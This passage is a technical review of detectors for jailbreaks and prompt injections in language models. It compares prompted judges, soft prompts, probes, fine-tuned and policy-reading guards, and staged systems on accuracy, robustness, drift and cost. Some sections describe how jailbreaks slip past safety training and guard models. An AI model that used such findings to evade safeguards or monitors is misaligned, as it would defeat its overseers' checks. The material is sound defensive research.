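The label l is 1 for a harmful question and 0 for a harmless one, and σ is the same function as in a probe's score. Before training, Δ is 0 and the loss on every question is log 2, about 0.69. The loss on a harmful question comes only from the first term, which shrinks as Δ rises, while the loss on a harmless question comes only from the second, which shrinks as Δ falls. Refusing everything would therefore reduce the loss on half the questions and increase it on the other half.

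The full loss has two more parts:

L = L_r + L_h + 0.001 · L_U

L_h has the same form as L_r but uses a function that predicts harmfulness instead of refusal. L_U penalises movement in directions outside the four dimensions, so that training doesn't disturb the rest of what the model represents.

The table shows averages over the eight models for the Llama 2 safety prompt, for an ordinary soft prompt trained on example answers, and for DRO. Both soft prompts started from the Llama 2 prompt. MaliciousInstruct is another set of harmful questions. The suffixes are strings, found by automatic search, that make models comply. AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to ordinary instructions with an older OpenAI model's answers.

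| Average over eight models (%) | No prompt | Safety prompt | Ordinary soft prompt | DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complied, AdvBench | 49.4 | 10.3 | 6.8 | 1.4 |
| Complied, MaliciousInstruct | 46.9 | 9.8 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Complied, AdvBench with suffixes | 54.1 | 13.3 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Preferred answers, AlpacaEval | 65.9 | 62.5 | 56.3 | 63.5 |

False refusals also fell, from an average of 7.1% with the written prompt to 2.0% with DRO on 100 new harmless questions. Together with the AdvBench figures, these rates give a d' of about 2.7 for the written prompt and 4.2 for DRO, with c close to 0 for both. These estimates are rough because they average very different models, and because the harmful and harmless requests come from different sources. Mistral 7B v0.1 alone accounts for about three quarters of the written prompt's failures on AdvBench. Still, a shift in the criterion can't explain why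 both kinds of error fell.

DRO seems to help the models use a signal of harm they already have when deciding whether to refuse, rather than teaching them to recognise harm. When Zheng and colleagues removed the refusal loss and kept the harmfulness loss, which trains the models to separate harmful from harmless questions more clearly, compliance on AdvBench stayed at 10.0%, about the same as with the written prompt. When they instead removed the harmfulness loss and kept the refusal loss, which trains the models to act on that separation, compliance was 0.5%. A d' measured from refusals can therefore rise even if the models are no better at recognising harm.

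The change needed was also very small. The researchers looked up the vocabulary word nearest to each trained vector, and for 18 of the 24 optimised soft prompts, those words were exactly the safety prompt that training had started from. The trained vectors lay between the vectors for actual words, so a search over wording could not have found them.

How well DRO works still depends on its training questions. When Zheng and colleagues replaced the matched harmful questions with instructions from AdvBench, the harmful and harmless examples differed in form as well as content. Compliance on MaliciousInstruct stayed at 1.6%, but the score on ordinary instructions fell from 63.5% to 59.0%. They suggest that the method had picked up features such as sentence format, the same kind of shortcut that misleads trained detectors.

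## Does fine-tuning change the decision boundary more deeply?

A detector's decision boundary divides the inputs it flags from those it lets through. Inside the model, the boundary runs through the space of activations, and the verdict depends on which side an input's activations fall. The claim that fine-tuning changes this boundary "more deeply" than a prompt does can mean at least three things:

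- Fine-tuning alters earlier layers than a prompt does, or more of the features that the model computes.
- Fine-tuning separates malicious and benign inputs that the model did not separate before.
- The effect of fine-tuning persists whatever prompt the model receives.

Proofs and toy models show that changing the weights can separate inputs that a prompt can't, but experiments inside real language models haven't yet shown this for malicious inputs. In the closest available layer-by-layer comparison, examples in the prompt reorganised the early layers more than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuned behaviour persists in many cases when the prompt changes, but attackers can still write inputs that get around it.

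### Four points and one readout

Suppose a model represents each input by two numbers, x₁ and x₂. Two harmful inputs have the activations (1, 2) and (−1, 2), and two harmless ones have (1, −2) and (−1, −2). The second number separates the two kinds perfectly. But the model's readout, the set of weights that turns activations into a score, uses only the first:

score = 1·x₁ + 0·x₂

Suppose also that a prompt adds the same vector to all four points, and that the detector flags any score above 0.

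| Change | Harmful scores | Harmless scores | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | One of each |
| Prompt adds (3, 0) | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | All four |
| Prompt adds (0, 3) | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | One of each |
| New readout weights (0, 1) | 2, 2 | −2, −2 | Only the harmful two |

Whatever vector the prompt adds, the two harmful inputs get the same pair of scores as the two harmless ones. The prompt can only do what a new threshold would do, so the criterion c changes and the sensitivity d' stays at 0. Changing the readout's weights separates the harmful inputs from the harmless ones.

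Fine-tuning could find those weights, but a probe could also find them without changing the model, because the information was already in the model but unused.

The example also assumes that the readout acts directly on the activations. Suppose instead that a later layer contains a unit that outputs x₂ − 2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and that the model adds twice this output to the score. Without a prompt, the unit outputs 0 for all four points, so the scores don't change. If a prompt adds (0, 2) to the activations, the unit outputs 2 for the harmful inputs and still 0 for the harmless ones. The harmful scores become 5 and 3, the harmless scores stay at 1 and −1, and a threshold of 2 separates them. The prompt separates the inputs by activating a unit the model already had, so whether a prompt can improve a real detector depends on what the detector's later layers contain.

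### What a prompt can do in one attention layer

Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, proved that a prompt has a similar limit in attention, the part of a language model that passes information between tokens. At each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of values from the tokens it can read. The weight that token i gives to token j is:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ir)

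The sum runs over all the tokens r that the head can read, and s_ij is a matching score that the head computes from the two tokens using its trained weights. Now place one extra token, either a word or a trained vector, before the content. It adds a term to the sum at the bottom and leaves the top unchanged. If token i gives a share p_i of its attention to the extra token, the new weights and the head's new output are:

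A'_ij = (1 − p_i) · A_ij

t'_i = p_i · v + (1 − p_i) · t_i

Here t_i is the output without the prefix, and v is the value that the prefix contributes, which is the same for every input.

For example, suppose a head gives three content tokens 60%, 30% and 10% of its attention. A prefix that takes half of the attention leaves them with 30%, 15% and 5%. The first token still gets twice as much as the second and six times as much as the third, and no prefix can change those ratios. Fine-tuning can change them because it changes the weights that produce the matching scores.

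Unlike in the four-point example, the prefix pushes some activations further than others, because the share p_i depends on the input. It still pushes them all towards the same v. A longer prefix offers more directions, one for each token. But Petrov and colleagues found that with trained prefixes, the split of attention among the prefix tokens hardly varied with the input, so the prefixes made little use of the extra directions.

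They then tested the consequences on small transformers that process lists of digits. The table shows the results for prefix tuning, the most flexible kind of prompt.

| Learned in pretraining | New task | Accuracy with a trained prefix | Accuracy with changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting upwards | Sorting downwards | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Sorting up, sorting down, adding 1, adding 2 | Any one of the four | 90–98% | High, no figure given |
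| The same four tasks | Sorting up, then adding 1 | 93% | – |
| The same four tasks | Counting how often each digit occurs | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

The prefix could pick out a skill the model had already learned, or combine two of them, but it couldn't teach the model to sort in the other direction or to count. A LoRA update with exactly as many trained parameters did teach counting, so the prefix didn't fail at counting because it had too few.

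If these results carry over to detectors, whether a prompt works should depend on whether the model can already recognise the attack. Some earlier results fit this. Large chat models could recognise plainly worded harmful requests when asked directly, while Alderete and colleagues' small models needed fine-tuning first. But the small models may have failed simply because nobody had trained them to follow instructions.

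### From one layer to a whole model

The proof is exact for a single layer, but a language model has dozens. By the second layer, the prefix has already altered the content's activations, so it can change which content tokens attend to which. Petrov and colleagues derived the effect on the second layer's attention for a simplified model with nothing between the two attention layers. The new matching score has a constant part, a part that depends on the content of token i, a part that depends on the content of token j, and a scaled-down copy of the original score. A prompt could thus make a head attend more to commands wherever they occur. Unlike fine-tuning, it could not give the head a new rule for matching pairs of tokens, such as a command and the document around it.

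Real models also have nonlinear steps between attention layers, like the extra unit in the four-point example. Petrov and colleagues offer arguments about these steps but no proof. The body of their paper calls fine-tuning "strictly more powerful", but what they showed is closer to the abstract of the April 2024 version, which calls prompting and prefix tuning only "potentially less expressive".

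*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), by the same group, proves that adding a prefix to a single attention head is enough to approximate any continuous function, and that a deep enough transformer with a prefix can approximate any function from sequences to sequences. Although this seems to conflict with the group's earlier result, the two are compatible because the later proof only shows that suitable frozen weights exist. With such weights, the prefix determines which function the transformer computes. There is no reason to expect ordinary training on text to produce them, and the proof doesn't show that any existing model has them.

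Written prompts face a further limit because their number is finite. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) proves that for some sets of questions, no transformer can produce every possible set of answers by changing only a prompt of reasonable length. This is plausible because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 2^1,497 prompts of 100 tokens, while there are 2^1,500 ways to give each of 1,500 inputs one of two labels. Some labellings are therefore out of reach for prompts of that length. This matters little for a detector, because the labels it needs to reproduce follow a pattern.

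Yu and colleagues also show that, with high probability, a prompt much longer than the task can make the model give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends in the same token. A detector affected this way would have a d' of 0 for those inputs. Their experiments demonstrate the theory only on a small scale, so it isn't clear when a long safety policy would have this effect on a commercial model.

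In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) explain the limits of prompting in terms of evidence. A model trained on many kinds of sequence learns to infer the kind from context, and a prompt supplies extra evidence before the sequence begins. The researchers trained small networks to predict coin flips, with every possible bias equally common in the training data, and then adapted the networks to new sets of coins.

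For a single coin with a bias of 0.2, a soft prompt of six vectors gave the best possible predictions. For sequences that came from either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin, no prompt did, not even a soft prompt of 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both solved this two-coin task. Prompts probably failed because more evidence narrows the network's estimate toward a single bias, while the task requires it to weigh exactly two.

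In another of their experiments, a soft prompt made a transformer with random, untrained weights predict flips of coins with unknown bias almost as well as possible, at least for sequences no longer than those used to train the prompt. Soft prompts can evidently do more than call up learned skills, since they can also use computations the model was never trained to perform. Throughout, the best written prompts of the same length performed much worse than soft prompts.

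*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical limit on fine-tuning's advantage over prompting. If the labelled examples all fit in the prompt and come from the same task as the new input, fine-tuning can beat prompting only by as much as the model loses by using those examples poorly. The limit doesn't apply to the usual comparison of detectors, in which the prompted judge gets a short instruction and the fine-tuned one trains on thousands of examples.

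The theory shows that some tasks need new weights. Recognising jailbreaks or injections may be one of them, depending on what a given model has already learned, so experiments on real models are needed to find out.

### Which layers change

*The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Doimo, Serra and colleagues, 2024) compares prompting and fine-tuning layer by layer. Llama and Mistral models answered multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, either with up to five solved examples in the prompt or after LoRA fine-tuning. The researchers adjusted the fine-tuning to reach about the same accuracy as prompting with five examples.

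At each layer, the researchers clustered the questions by their activations at the last token. They then measured how well the clusters matched the questions' subjects or the letters of their answers, using the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for no match and 1 for a perfect one.

| Match between clusters and labels | Subject, early layers, five examples | Answer, late layers, five examples | Answer, late layers, fine-tuned |
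|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82 | below 0.05 | about 0.25 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.72 | 0.35–0.40 | about 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.63 | below 0.05 | about 0.20 |

Without examples in the prompt, the match with subjects never exceeded 0.27, and fine-tuning with LoRA changed the early layers little. It mainly affected the second half of the network, where the model determines its answer, and sharpened the groups near the output. Examples in the prompt reorganised the early layers. On this evidence, prompting reaches earlier layers than fine-tuning does, which is the opposite of the claim. In the largest model, the late layers looked similar under both methods.

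The early clusters may be less impressive than they look, because the prompt text alone could group questions by subject. The examples came from a pool with five questions per subject, so this could happen if each question's examples shared its subject. A short safety instruction that is identical for every input would not have this effect. The fine-tuning set was also small, and its task was unrelated to harm. A detector fully fine-tuned on tens of thousands of prompts might change much more.

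Research on safety training also finds the largest effects in later layers. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) examined the difference ΔW between a model's weights before and after safety fine-tuning. They studied small transformers trained on an artificial language and checked some results on Llama models. In the small transformers' last layers, ΔW strongly affected unsafe inputs along a few directions and barely affected safe inputs. The outputs it added lay mostly outside the range the original weights could produce.

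Safety fine-tuning in these models was therefore a narrow change, which contradicts the idea that it alters more features. But it added something that the old layer could not have computed, and Petrov and colleagues' proof suggests that a prompt could not easily do that within a single layer. Jain and colleagues also scaled the change by a factor α, making the new weights W + αΔW. With α above 1, models trained with the weakest of their three methods became more resistant to jailbreaks and still handled safe inputs well.

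### Recognising harm or preparing to refuse

The strongest evidence that fine-tuning separates inputs also comes from Jain and colleagues. In their artificial language, each instruction combines an operation with text to apply it to, as "design" can be combined with "bicycle" or "bomb". Neither part is unsafe by itself. Safety fine-tuning taught the models to carry out safe combinations and answer unsafe ones with a special empty token.

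To measure separation, the researchers took the average activation μ for safe inputs and for unsafe inputs, and computed for each new input:

τ = distance to μ_unsafe − distance to μ_safe

A positive τ means the input's activation a lies closer to the safe average. After fine-tuning, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, and stronger training methods moved the clusters further apart. The researchers found a similar pattern when they compared the Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models with the original pretrained models. The Llama comparison is harder to interpret because the chat models had also learned to follow instructions in general.

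This result doesn't show that the models had learned to recognise harm, although it looks like the four-point example in a trained network. Jain and colleagues averaged activations over the tokens where the model produces its answer. All unsafe inputs lead to the same answer there, so they would cluster even if fine-tuning had taught the model nothing new about which inputs are unsafe. After training, one direction accounted for 62% of the variation among unsafe inputs and 12% among safe ones, a pattern that a single shared refusal would produce. A larger distance between two clusters also doesn't mean that they overlapped before. Only a probe that failed on the original model and succeeded on the fine-tuned one would show that they had.

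Zhao and colleagues, who found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, provide evidence that fine-tuning can change refusal alone. They fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, as an attacker might. The models stopped refusing, but their internal signal of harmfulness hardly changed. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that refusal also weakens when the fine-tuning has no malicious purpose. In both cases, a simple probe could still detect harmfulness from the model's internal representations.

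If fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing harmful requests while it still recognizes them as harmful, safety training may have taught the model to refuse without teaching it to recognize harm. Zhao and colleagues don't draw this inference. They leave open whether safety training teaches models what harm is or mainly how to refuse, and they studied only models that had already been through it. They found that the direction for harmfulness varies between categories of risk, while the direction for refusal is more uniform. Fine-tuning on one category could therefore change refusals in every category but change the recognition of harm only in that one, or not at all.

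Newer work supports the separation but raises a doubt about how to measure it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) found that the harm direction in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, separated harmful requests from similar harmless ones with a d' of 5.01 and had a cosine similarity of only 0.16 with the refusal direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) measured the same kind of harm direction in 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the last token of the instruction explained the readings. Some of what looks like a judgement of harm may therefore just reflect how the request ends, and such a signal would easily survive fine-tuning.

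Fine-tuning can also target the connection between the two signals. *HARC* describes a way to train a model so that its harmfulness and refusal directions move together, both while it reads the request and while it answers. The paper reports better safety with no loss of general ability. As with the new readout in the four-point example, the gain comes from using information that the model already has.

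The evidence so far concerns models that answer users. A guard model instead outputs a verdict on harm, so training it is more likely to change how it represents harm. Peng and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning their guard had done more than shift its boundary, though its harmless training and test prompts came from the same collection. However, Cunningham and colleagues' probe almost matched a fine-tuned detector without changing the model's weights. A strong model's activations can evidently separate most such attacks before it is fine-tuned as a detector, so deeper changes would add little.

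### Base models and instruction-tuned models

If safety training makes harm more prominent in a model's activations, a probe should generalise better on a safety-trained chat model than on its base model. Wang and colleagues, whose probes failed on new datasets, tested this with three pairs of base and chat models. They trained each probe on Alpaca's ordinary instructions and a set of harmful questions, and tested it on AdvBench.

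| Harmful requests caught in AdvBench (%) | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 45.7 | 43.4 |

The probes did about equally badly on both kinds of model. Wang and colleagues write that the probes did marginally better on the instruction-tuned models, but in their figures this is true only for Gemma. For Llama and Qwen, the probes did worse on the instruction-tuned versions. On data from familiar sources, all six probes were more than 99% accurate.

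This counts against the idea that such training rearranges a model's activations around harm. A plot of the instruction-tuned models' activations also counts against it, because harmful requests fell into the same clusters as harmless rewrites with the same grammar. The largest differences between activations seem to depend more on a request's form than on its content.

The result is weaker evidence about how well the models recognise harmful requests. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so the table shows true-positive rates at one threshold, and a difference of a few points could come from a change in either d' or c. The probes had also learned shortcuts that would make them unreliable on any model, and the instruction-tuned models could recognise harmful requests when prompted directly. Instruction tuning also trains a model for much more than safety, so the comparison can't show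 what fine-tuning a model as a detector would do.

### Does the effect survive a different prompt?

A developer can restore the original model by removing a safety prompt or soft prompt. The effects of fine-tuning persist by design, in the narrow sense that the fine-tuned weights process every input, whatever text comes first.

The verdict still depends on the whole input, including the parts an attacker writes. Peng and colleagues got their many-shot attacks past a fine-tuned guard by adding one sentence. A prompt can also counteract changes to a model's weights. Arditi and colleagues edited Llama 2's weights to stop it from refusing requests, but adding Meta's safety prompt restored many of the refusals.

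Jain and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks work on fine-tuned models because the weight change acts on activations similar to those of the unsafe training inputs. In their experiments, successful jailbreaks produced activations close to those of safe inputs, so the change barely affected them. The resemblance was closer for more effective attacks. Against one of the stronger training methods, attack success rates ranged from 31.5% for instructions that paired a safe operation with an unsafe one to 97.2% for a text that mixed safe and unsafe material.

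Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal but leave a strong harmfulness signal. This is consistent with the clusters Jain and colleagues found if those clusters mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. An input could then look harmful when the model finishes reading the request but safe when it answers. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that reads the harmfulness signal from the model's existing activations. On Qwen2, it caught 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3, which Meta fine-tuned for the task, caught 17.8%.

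Fine-tuning gives some protection against small changes to an input. Jain and colleagues measured how much a model's output shifts when its input changes slightly. Safety fine-tuning made the models less sensitive around unsafe inputs and more sensitive around safe ones. Models trained with the stronger methods showed the largest effect and were also harder to attack.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, where their optimised prompt injection attacks succeeded less often against full fine-tuning than against soft prompts. This is the best evidence that changing the weights resists attacks better than changing the prompt, although the models' task was to ignore injections rather than label them.

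Petrov and colleagues also argue that if a prompt can only call up skills a model already has, a successful jailbreak of a safety-trained model shows that the training hid the harmful skills instead of removing them. This argument extends their one-layer result to whole models, so it is suggestive at most. It is consistent with the results of Zhao and colleagues, who retrained models to accept harmful requests and found that the refusals disappeared but the signal of harmfulness remained.

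## What does each method cost to build, run and revise?

A prompted judge, a general model working from instructions alone, is the quickest detector to build and usually the most expensive to run. Fine-tuning costs more at the start because the developer has to collect data and train a model, but the finished guard can be much smaller and therefore cheaper to run. Probes and soft prompts add the least to running costs, but only someone with access to a model's internals can make them.

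| Method | Examples needed | Access needed | Running cost | Adjustable threshold | To revise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | Test cases only | Text | A pass through a large model | Only with token probabilities | Edit the text |
| Searched wording | Hundreds | Text | The same | The same | Rerun the search |
| Soft prompt in the answering model | Thousands | Gradients | Under 10% more compute | No | Retrain the vectors |
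| Probe | Thousands | Activations | Close to zero | Yes | Refit the probe |
| Fine-tuned guard | Thousands or more | The guard's own weights | A pass through a smaller model | Yes | New data and retraining |

### Data and access

A fine-tuned guard takes in text and returns a label, so a developer can place it in front of a hosted model without access to that model's internals. A probe needs the answering model's activations, and Wang, Ji and colleagues note in their survey of jailbreak guardrails that this rules out most closed models for anyone but their owners. A probe also works only with the model it was fitted to. Cunningham and colleagues ran their probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe in their final system reads the activations of Sonnet 4.5, the model it protects.

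Training on thousands of prompts does not always require labelling them. Alfarra and colleagues trained their soft prompts on 5,000 or 10,000 unlabelled prompts, because a guard model scored the answers. Training can also be quick. Chen and colleagues trained five vectors on 51,000 examples in one hour on four data-centre GPUs.

Long inputs can make a probe expensive to build. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to spot requests for help with cyberattacks. They then hid such requests among whole code repositories, in prompts close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. A probe that averaged its scores over the whole input missed 99% of these attacks, because a few harmful tokens hardly change the average.

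Training a more flexible probe on long inputs cut the misses to 1.3%, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. Changing how the probe combines its scores avoided most of that cost. The preferred design takes a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Trained only on short inputs, it missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged about as many harmless long inputs as the probe trained on long inputs did.

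### Running costs

A separate detector has to process the same input as the answering model. In 1,000 real conversations sampled by Sharma and colleagues, inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and answers about 600. Their two Constitutional Classifiers, fine-tuned from the small Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The prompted judges cost more because they ran on Sonnet itself. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the researchers' token counts imply that a judge with only an instruction would add about 89% to the bill, and one that reasons first would add about 100%.

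These estimates leave out the judge's instructions and examples, because a provider can process a fixed prompt once and reuse the result. But the prompt grows with every example. Sharma and colleagues limited each example to 1,000 tokens, so 32 examples together could be longer than the average conversation. They concluded that a developer can't add examples indefinitely. A fine-tuned guard can learn from any number of examples without becoming slower to run.

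A second model may not fit on a phone. Alfarra and colleagues report that their soft prompts added less than 1% to memory and less than 10% to compute, while a separate guard roughly doubled both. A guard that waits for the complete answer also delays the first word the user sees.

A soft prompt changes how the answering model behaves on every request it precedes, including harmless ones, whereas a separate detector does not change the answers it lets through. Chen and colleagues' vectors limit this problem because a developer can leave them out when the model handles only trusted text, and the provider can process requests with and without them in the same batch. A developer could also switch a LoRA update on and off, but that requires changes to the provider's systems.

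### When attacks are rare

Every false alarm also has a cost, and false alarms can far outnumber real attacks. If π is the share of inputs that are malicious, the share of a detector's alarms that are right is:

πH / (πH + (1 − π)FA)

Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is malicious, and a detector has a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 inputs, it catches 95 of the 100 attacks and flags 999 of the 99,900 benign inputs. Of its 1,094 alarms, 95, or about 9%, are real attacks. Catching every attack would barely change that percentage, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

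For this reason, *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) compares jailbreak detectors at false-positive rates as low as 0.1%. Kramár and colleagues set their probes' thresholds by giving the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate. If 1 input in 1,000 is malicious, this weighting treats one missed attack as about 100 times as bad as one false alarm, even though it favors a low false-positive rate, because each point on that rate affects 999 times as many inputs as a point on the miss rate.

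A judge that outputs only yes or no is hard to adjust to meet such a limit. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests and missed 8.6% of short attacks. If 1 in 1,000 requests were an attack, about 23% of its alarms would be correct.

A developer who needed a false-positive rate of 0.1% from Flash would have no threshold to raise. The researchers tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement, though a different wording might still help. Replacing Flash with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the false-positive rate to 0.2% but raised the miss rate to 16%. Ignoring two thirds of Flash's alarms at random would bring the rate down to 0.1%, but it would also discard two thirds of the attacks Flash caught, and still only 23% of the remaining alarms would be right. A threshold does better because it discards the least certain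 alarms first.

The decision models tested in late 2026 avoid this problem because the developer can edit the written question and still set a threshold on the probability.

### Changing the policy

A developer can rewrite a judge's policy in minutes. Changing what a fine-tuned guard blocks takes longer, even when its training also began with a written policy. Sharma and colleagues can also add a topic to their constitution in minutes, but they must then generate new data, retrain the detectors and set the thresholds again. They used this process to reduce false alarms by adding the harmless topics that an earlier version had wrongly blocked.

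Both kinds of detector need testing after a change, so a careful release takes longer than the edit itself, which may take only minutes. To show with 95% confidence that a detector flags no more than 0.1% of benign inputs, a developer has to run it on about 3,000 benign inputs without a false alarm.

### Attacks that change over time

A detector can also go out of date even if the policy stays the same. Piet and colleagues measured this with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023. They made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from templates on a website where people voted on them. For each day, they drew ten templates at random, favouring popular and fast-rising ones, and added a different harmful request to each. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

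They then tried retraining the detector as new data arrived, using either correct labels from people or the detector's own labels. The table shows the share of jailbreaks caught.

| Starting data and method | False-positive rate | No retraining | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month, retrained weekly | 0.1% | 95.8% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| One week, retrained weekly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.8% |
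| One week, retrained monthly | 0.3% | 95.5% | 95.6% | 99.8% |
| One month, frozen model with a trained head, retrained weekly | 1% | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With a month of human labels to start from, the detector stayed up to date by retraining on its own labels, with no further human labelling. When it started with only a week of human labels and was retrained monthly, its own labels were almost useless. The method in the last row is in effect a probe. It did as well as the fine-tuned model when people supplied the labels. Retraining it on its own labels gave slightly worse results than not retraining it, but Piet and colleagues ran that comparison only once, so the small drop may be due to chance.

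Self-labelling would probably work less well on real traffic. The website supplied only 76 different templates, so many of the later attacks repeated earlier ones with a new request. About one input in six was malicious, so nearly all the inputs that a good detector labelled as attacks were attacks. If 1 in 1,000 were malicious, half of the inputs labelled as attacks at a 0.1% false-positive rate would be benign, and the detector would train on those errors. Any attack the detector missed would also enter the next training set as a benign example. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers don't adapt to the detector, so they did not test how someone might exploit this.

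Self-labelling also fails when an attack is entirely new. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods absent from its training data. For such attacks, Piet and colleagues built a monitor that tests an input's effect on a model. When an answer looks harmful, the monitor replaces the harmful request in the input with each of ten known harmful requests and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the monitor labels the input a jailbreak.

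The monitor caught 51% and 79% of the same attacks. But it needs ten extra answers for each suspicious input and can run only after the model has given its original answer, so it is more useful for finding new training examples than for blocking attacks.

### Guards that read the policy

Fine-tuning can also train a guard to apply whatever policy the prompt contains, so a developer can change the policy without retraining the guard. OpenAI released two such open-weight guards, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. Each takes a policy and a text, reasons about how the policy applies, and gives a verdict. An ordinary trained classifier is not given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labelled examples, as OpenAI explains in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025).

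OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the guards with the models OpenAI made them from. In the hardest test, each model applied several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if every label was right.

| Model | Several policies, all correct (%) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 (%) | ToxicChat, F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1 | 78.7 | 75.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6 | 82.9 | 79.9 |
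| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5 | 80.4 | 76.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3 | 82.9 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 43.2 | 79.8 | 81.0 |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2 | 82.8 | 81.3 |

Both models in each gpt-oss pair had a policy in the prompt, so the difference in their scores comes from fine-tuning, which added 11 to 14 points on OpenAI's own test and about 3 to 4 on the public ones. The smaller guard also slightly outperformed GPT-5 on the test with several policies, which suggests that learning to follow policies can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

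OpenAI says, without giving figures, that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better than these guards, and it recommends training one for more complex risks. The guards also give their verdicts as text, so setting a false-positive limit is as hard for a developer as it is with any judge that answers yes or no.

The training weakened some of the models' other abilities. When OpenAI used them as chatbots and tried to trick them into saying a forbidden phrase, the 20b model's resistance rate fell from 64% before the training to 51% after it, and the 120b model's fell from 78% to 73%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the guards as chatbots, but guards also read text written by attackers, and the report includes no test of whether instructions in that text can change a guard's verdict.

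Reasoning about every input takes a lot of compute. OpenAI says that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some of its launches. The company therefore uses small classifiers to pick out inputs on topics such as biology and self-harm, and sends only those to Safety Reasoner.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger detector

Such a staged system saves money because the larger detector reads only a fraction of the exchanges. In the earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a small fine-tuned detector read every exchange and passed about 10% to one that cost three times as much. If the larger detector costs 1 unit per exchange, the average cost is 1/3 + 0.1, or about 0.43 units. The small detector accounts for more than three quarters of that average, despite its lower cost per exchange, because it reads everything.

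Replacing the small detector with the probe, which uses almost no compute and passes 5.5% of exchanges to the larger detector, cuts average compute to about 0.055 units. This matches the eightfold saving the researchers report. They also report that the final system adds only 3.5% as much compute as the older design, which had separate input and output detectors. If the older design added about as much as the 23.7% Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%. Staging accounts for only part of the improvement, because a newer, more efficient version of the larger detector had already cut that detector's compute to a third.

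The system refuses only about 1 in 110 of the exchanges that the probe sends to the larger detector. A 5.5% false-positive rate would make the probe unusable alone, but here a false alarm only triggers a second check. The developer can therefore set the probe's threshold low enough to catch nearly every attack. The threshold has to be low because the larger detector cannot catch an attack that the probe misses.

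Kramár and colleagues' system instead lets the probe decide the clear cases in both directions. It uses two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score:

- At or below τ₁, the input passes.
- At or above τ₂, the system flags it.
- Between the two, a prompted Gemini model decides.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, this system had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash reduced the error further, but sending many more raised it again. The confidence intervals overlap for most settings, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

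The two thresholds also make a yes-or-no judge easier to tune. Raising τ₁ sends fewer low-scoring inputs to Gemini, which lowers the false-positive rate without changing the judge's prompt. The developer can edit the written policy for the doubtful inputs that Gemini judges, but the probe applies the old policy to the rest until someone retrains it.
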